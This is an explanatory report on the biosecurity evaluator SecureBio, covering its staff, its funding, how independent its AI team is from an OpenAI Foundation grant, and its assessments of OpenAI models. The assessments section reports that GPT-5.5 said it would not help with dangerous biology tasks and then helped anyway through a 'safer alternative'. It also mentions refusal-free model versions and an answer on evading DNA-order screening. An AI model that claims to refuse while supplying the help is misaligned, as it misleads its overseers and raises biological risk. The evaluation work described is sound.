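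The assessments still need scientists as well as software. For the June 2026 model, SecureBio employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics manually questioned a version without its usual refusals. They found that it was a real help to experts but still needed human input because its judgment and perspective were limited, which a benchmark score alone would not have shown.

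### Other staff

MATS, which trains researchers and has a SecureBio AI stream, has profiles of several other members of the team. Peter Peneder, a senior research scientist by September 2026, builds evaluations of the biological risk from leading models and has a doctorate in bioinformatics (MATS's *Peter Peneder*). Nelly Mak, also a senior research scientist, works on evaluations and safeguards. Mak did a doctorate on the natural hosts of viruses that jump from animals to people, and postdoctoral research on HIV (MATS's *Nelly Mak*). Bryce Cai, the third author of ABC-Bench, is a senior research engineer (MATS's *Bryce Cai*). Sanyu Rajakumar, who has a degree in computational biology from Brown University, was working part-time on the evaluations in December 2025 (MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*).

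At least one early member has left. Evan Seeyave, an MIT graduate, worked at SecureBio on AI evaluations, ultraviolet protective equipment and the security of benchtop DNA synthesizers. He now works at the biotechnology software company LatchBio and leads TwentyTwo, an effort to improve security in the life sciences, according to *Evan Seeyave*, a profile from EBRC, a US engineering-biology consortium.

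## How separate the two programs are

When SecureBio announced the $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation in August 2026, it said that its AI team operates independently from Detection, with separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant funds Detection, but the AI team assesses OpenAI's models, so an outsider could reasonably ask whether the money would make those assessments more lenient.

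SecureBio did not define "leadership," "budgets" or "deliverables." In a strict sense, leadership is separate if nobody who directs the AI team's work also has to raise money for Detection. Budgets are separate if money for one program cannot help or hurt the other. Deliverables are separate if each team can produce what it owes its funders without the other team. SecureBio falls short of all three standards, though this matters much more for leadership and budgets than for deliverables.

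### Leadership

Kaufman directs Detection and Götting directs AI, but Mueller runs the whole organization and a single board oversees it. Mueller and the board are responsible for both Detection's finances and the credibility of the AI team's findings.

Mueller has also been closer to the AI team's work than an executive director needs to be. He signed its review of 2025 with Donoughe. Donoughe's farewell post shows that Mueller helped make the group's technical and strategic decisions, but not whether he helped decide what to write in an assessment.

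Under this arrangement, Kaufman, who needs money for Detection, has no obvious authority over Götting's reports. Mueller is less separate from those reports. The AI team's leaders also knew about the talks with the OpenAI Foundation while they were assessing an OpenAI model.

### Who pays for each program

Coefficient Giving supports both programs. It recommended its largest known grant to Detection in February 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. The date comes from *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*, a listing by Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Coefficient Giving's recommendations. Mueller and Donoughe list most of the AI team's other income.

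| Funder or client | Detection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $3.43 million, and $570,000 for a separate early-warning project | A multi-year grant, and $18,550 for an online dashboard of models' biology scores |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | None known | Several grants, including for research on AI agents and operational security |
| AI companies | None known | Licenses for its tests, and the costs of some assessments |
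| Governments | None known | A research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and part of a contract with the EU AI Office |

Either program can also use general funds, such as the $4 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for SecureBio's general support in November 2024. If the OpenAI Foundation now pays for things that Detection would otherwise have bought with general funds, more of those funds are left for the AI team. If Detection lost a large grant, Mueller and the board might use general funds to avoid layoffs, leaving less for the AI team. Each team may well have its own budget, but the same people decide how to divide the general funds.

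The AI team also takes money directly from companies whose models it assesses. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This is a closer link than the grant to Detection because the money goes to the same team that writes the report, so separating the two programs doesn't address it.

A related problem is that the team may end up assessing models whose safety depends partly on its own work on safeguards. According to Mueller and Donoughe, several developers used the team's filtering data directly in designing their models.

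Mueller says the team works with all the leading AI developers and all the major government AI agencies. Having many clients should make it easier for the team to displease one of them. But most of the developers presumably want to avoid looking reckless, so having many clients is less protection against a general tendency to be polite to them.

### The joint sequence-sorting tool

The clearest joint product is an AI tool the two teams built in 2025 to sort the sequences flagged by Detection's software. It analyzes each sequence, adds relevant context, and passes the most important ones to human experts. By August 2026 Detection was routinely using an AI-driven system to analyze flags, probably the same tool or its successor.

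Mueller and Donoughe wanted more projects of this kind, and Kaufman wrote in March 2026 that the two teams were working together more closely. Their deliverables therefore overlap somewhat. This doesn't seem to harm the AI team's independence, since deciding whether a viral sequence is worrying doesn't involve judging an AI company's product.

Detection also uses the AI team's results to argue for its own work. When it announced the grant, SecureBio pointed out that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, even in the experts' own fields. The case for an early-warning system is stronger when models look more dangerous, so SecureBio has a reason to exaggerate the danger, while the OpenAI money gives it a reason to play the danger down. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could overstate how much biology a model knows and still go easy on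 its developer's safeguards.

### The OpenAI Foundation grant

The grant is larger than SecureBio's total revenue from its founding through the end of 2024, about $15 million. It is also five times Detection's largest known grant from Coefficient Giving. It will pay for faster results, swab collection in three more cities, and sequencing 80 billion pairs of reads a week. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive. SecureBio will also check that the system doesn't systematically miss any class of virus, and will hire outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

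The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company that makes the models, so its endowment rises and falls with the company's value. The two also have almost the same board. The talks began with the company in May 2025, when Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who was then working on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later moved to the Foundation and continued the discussions there.

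The strongest incentive probably comes from the prospect of another grant. SecureBio plans to do most of the work within a year and says a system large enough to protect a country would need far more money, so Detection will be looking for new funding around the middle of 2027. The OpenAI Foundation is an obvious funder to ask, and by then the AI team will probably have assessed several more OpenAI models.

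Kaufman's own largest worry about the grant is that OpenAI could cite it as proof that the company is dealing with biological risk, and so escape pressure to take costlier measures that would help more. That worry has little to do with the AI team. He still thinks the grant is clearly worthwhile, because earlier warning is useful whatever OpenAI does, and he has urged people to keep pressing OpenAI.

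### What the safeguards prevent

SecureBio named three safeguards besides the separation of the teams. One restricts the grant to Detection, which keeps OpenAI Foundation money out of the AI team's salaries and stops the Foundation from directly rewarding a favorable report. But the grant could still free up general funds for other work, and Mueller may still care whether Detection gets another grant.

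SecureBio also says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organization may research, publish or say. Such limits could let a funder block or delay a critical report. Kaufman thinks the main danger is that the team will gradually become more generous to the funder without anyone asking it to. He has promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team. That promise would help against open pressure, but if the team changed gradually, he would have no specific act to object to.

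The last safeguard is the AI team's policy of judging models solely on their merits. By itself this is only a statement of intent. It gets more force from the rules that SecureBio published in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, shortly before it announced the grant:

- No payment may depend on the results of an assessment.
- Developers may not have organizational or financial control over SecureBio's research or assessments.
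- SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings.
- Every public report must disclose whether SecureBio received funding for the assessment, along with other relevant conflicts of interest.

The disclosure rule is the most useful one here. A large grant from the OpenAI Foundation to another part of SecureBio is surely a relevant conflict when the AI team assesses an OpenAI model. If SecureBio mentions the grant in each report, readers can take it into account when judging the findings. The rules also commit SecureBio to publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't have only the developer's summary.

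In July 2026, before SecureBio announced the grant, the biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026) welcomed the principles as a way of "staying genuinely independent" of the developers whose models SecureBio grades.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, has a stricter rule on grants. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out miscellaneous grants and investments from any organization whose models Apollo tests or expects to test, though Apollo does charge for the tests themselves. Under such a rule, SecureBio could not have taken the money from OpenAI itself. Whether it could have taken the money from the Foundation would depend on whether the Foundation and OpenAI count as one organization, and their shared ownership and boards make it hard to treat them as unrelated.

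### Three assessments of OpenAI models

The best test of these safeguards is the AI team's published work on OpenAI. The team had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, when the Foundation had given encouraging signals about the grant but had not decided. It published its findings while the decision was still pending.

Some of those findings were awkward for OpenAI. SecureBio reported that the model sometimes said it would not help with a dangerous task and then helped anyway, by working through a supposedly safer alternative that also answered the original question. On the planning task in ABLE, the model said in every run that it would not help, but it often produced a plan that met many of the scoring criteria. The team concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still "a critical biosecurity consideration".

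The report was harsh in places, but the three scientists who questioned the model by hand, for about 22 hours in total, found its refusals relatively robust. The team also said it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. Kaufman regards the episode as the strongest evidence that the grant did not influence the AI team. It is good evidence that nobody suppressed bad news, but it can't rule out small differences in tone or emphasis, because there is no version of the report written without the prospect of the grant to compare it with.

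The team also criticized GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's June model. SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A team trying to please OpenAI would have had good reason to omit that comparison. The summary post ends by thanking OpenAI's safety team for the opportunity. It does not mention payment, though the full report may.

GPT-6 Astra is the harder case because OpenAI released it in September, after the grant was public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, summarizes SecureBio's assessment. SecureBio tested an ordinary pre-release version, a version without the usual refusals, and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI turned off its production filters for the capability tests.

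Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test but scored lower than Sol on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). The version without refusals did better than Sol at rebuilding published biological AI tools. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading DNA-order screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted the method would be practical.

OpenAI says that SecureBio also examined refusals and questioned the model by hand, but OpenAI's summary includes no results for either. SecureBio had found Sol weak on refusals, so its own account of them would be especially valuable. The summary also omits the assessors' names, who paid for the work and the Foundation's grant. It is therefore unclear who signed the assessment and whether SecureBio disclosed the grant with it, as its own rules would require in a public report.
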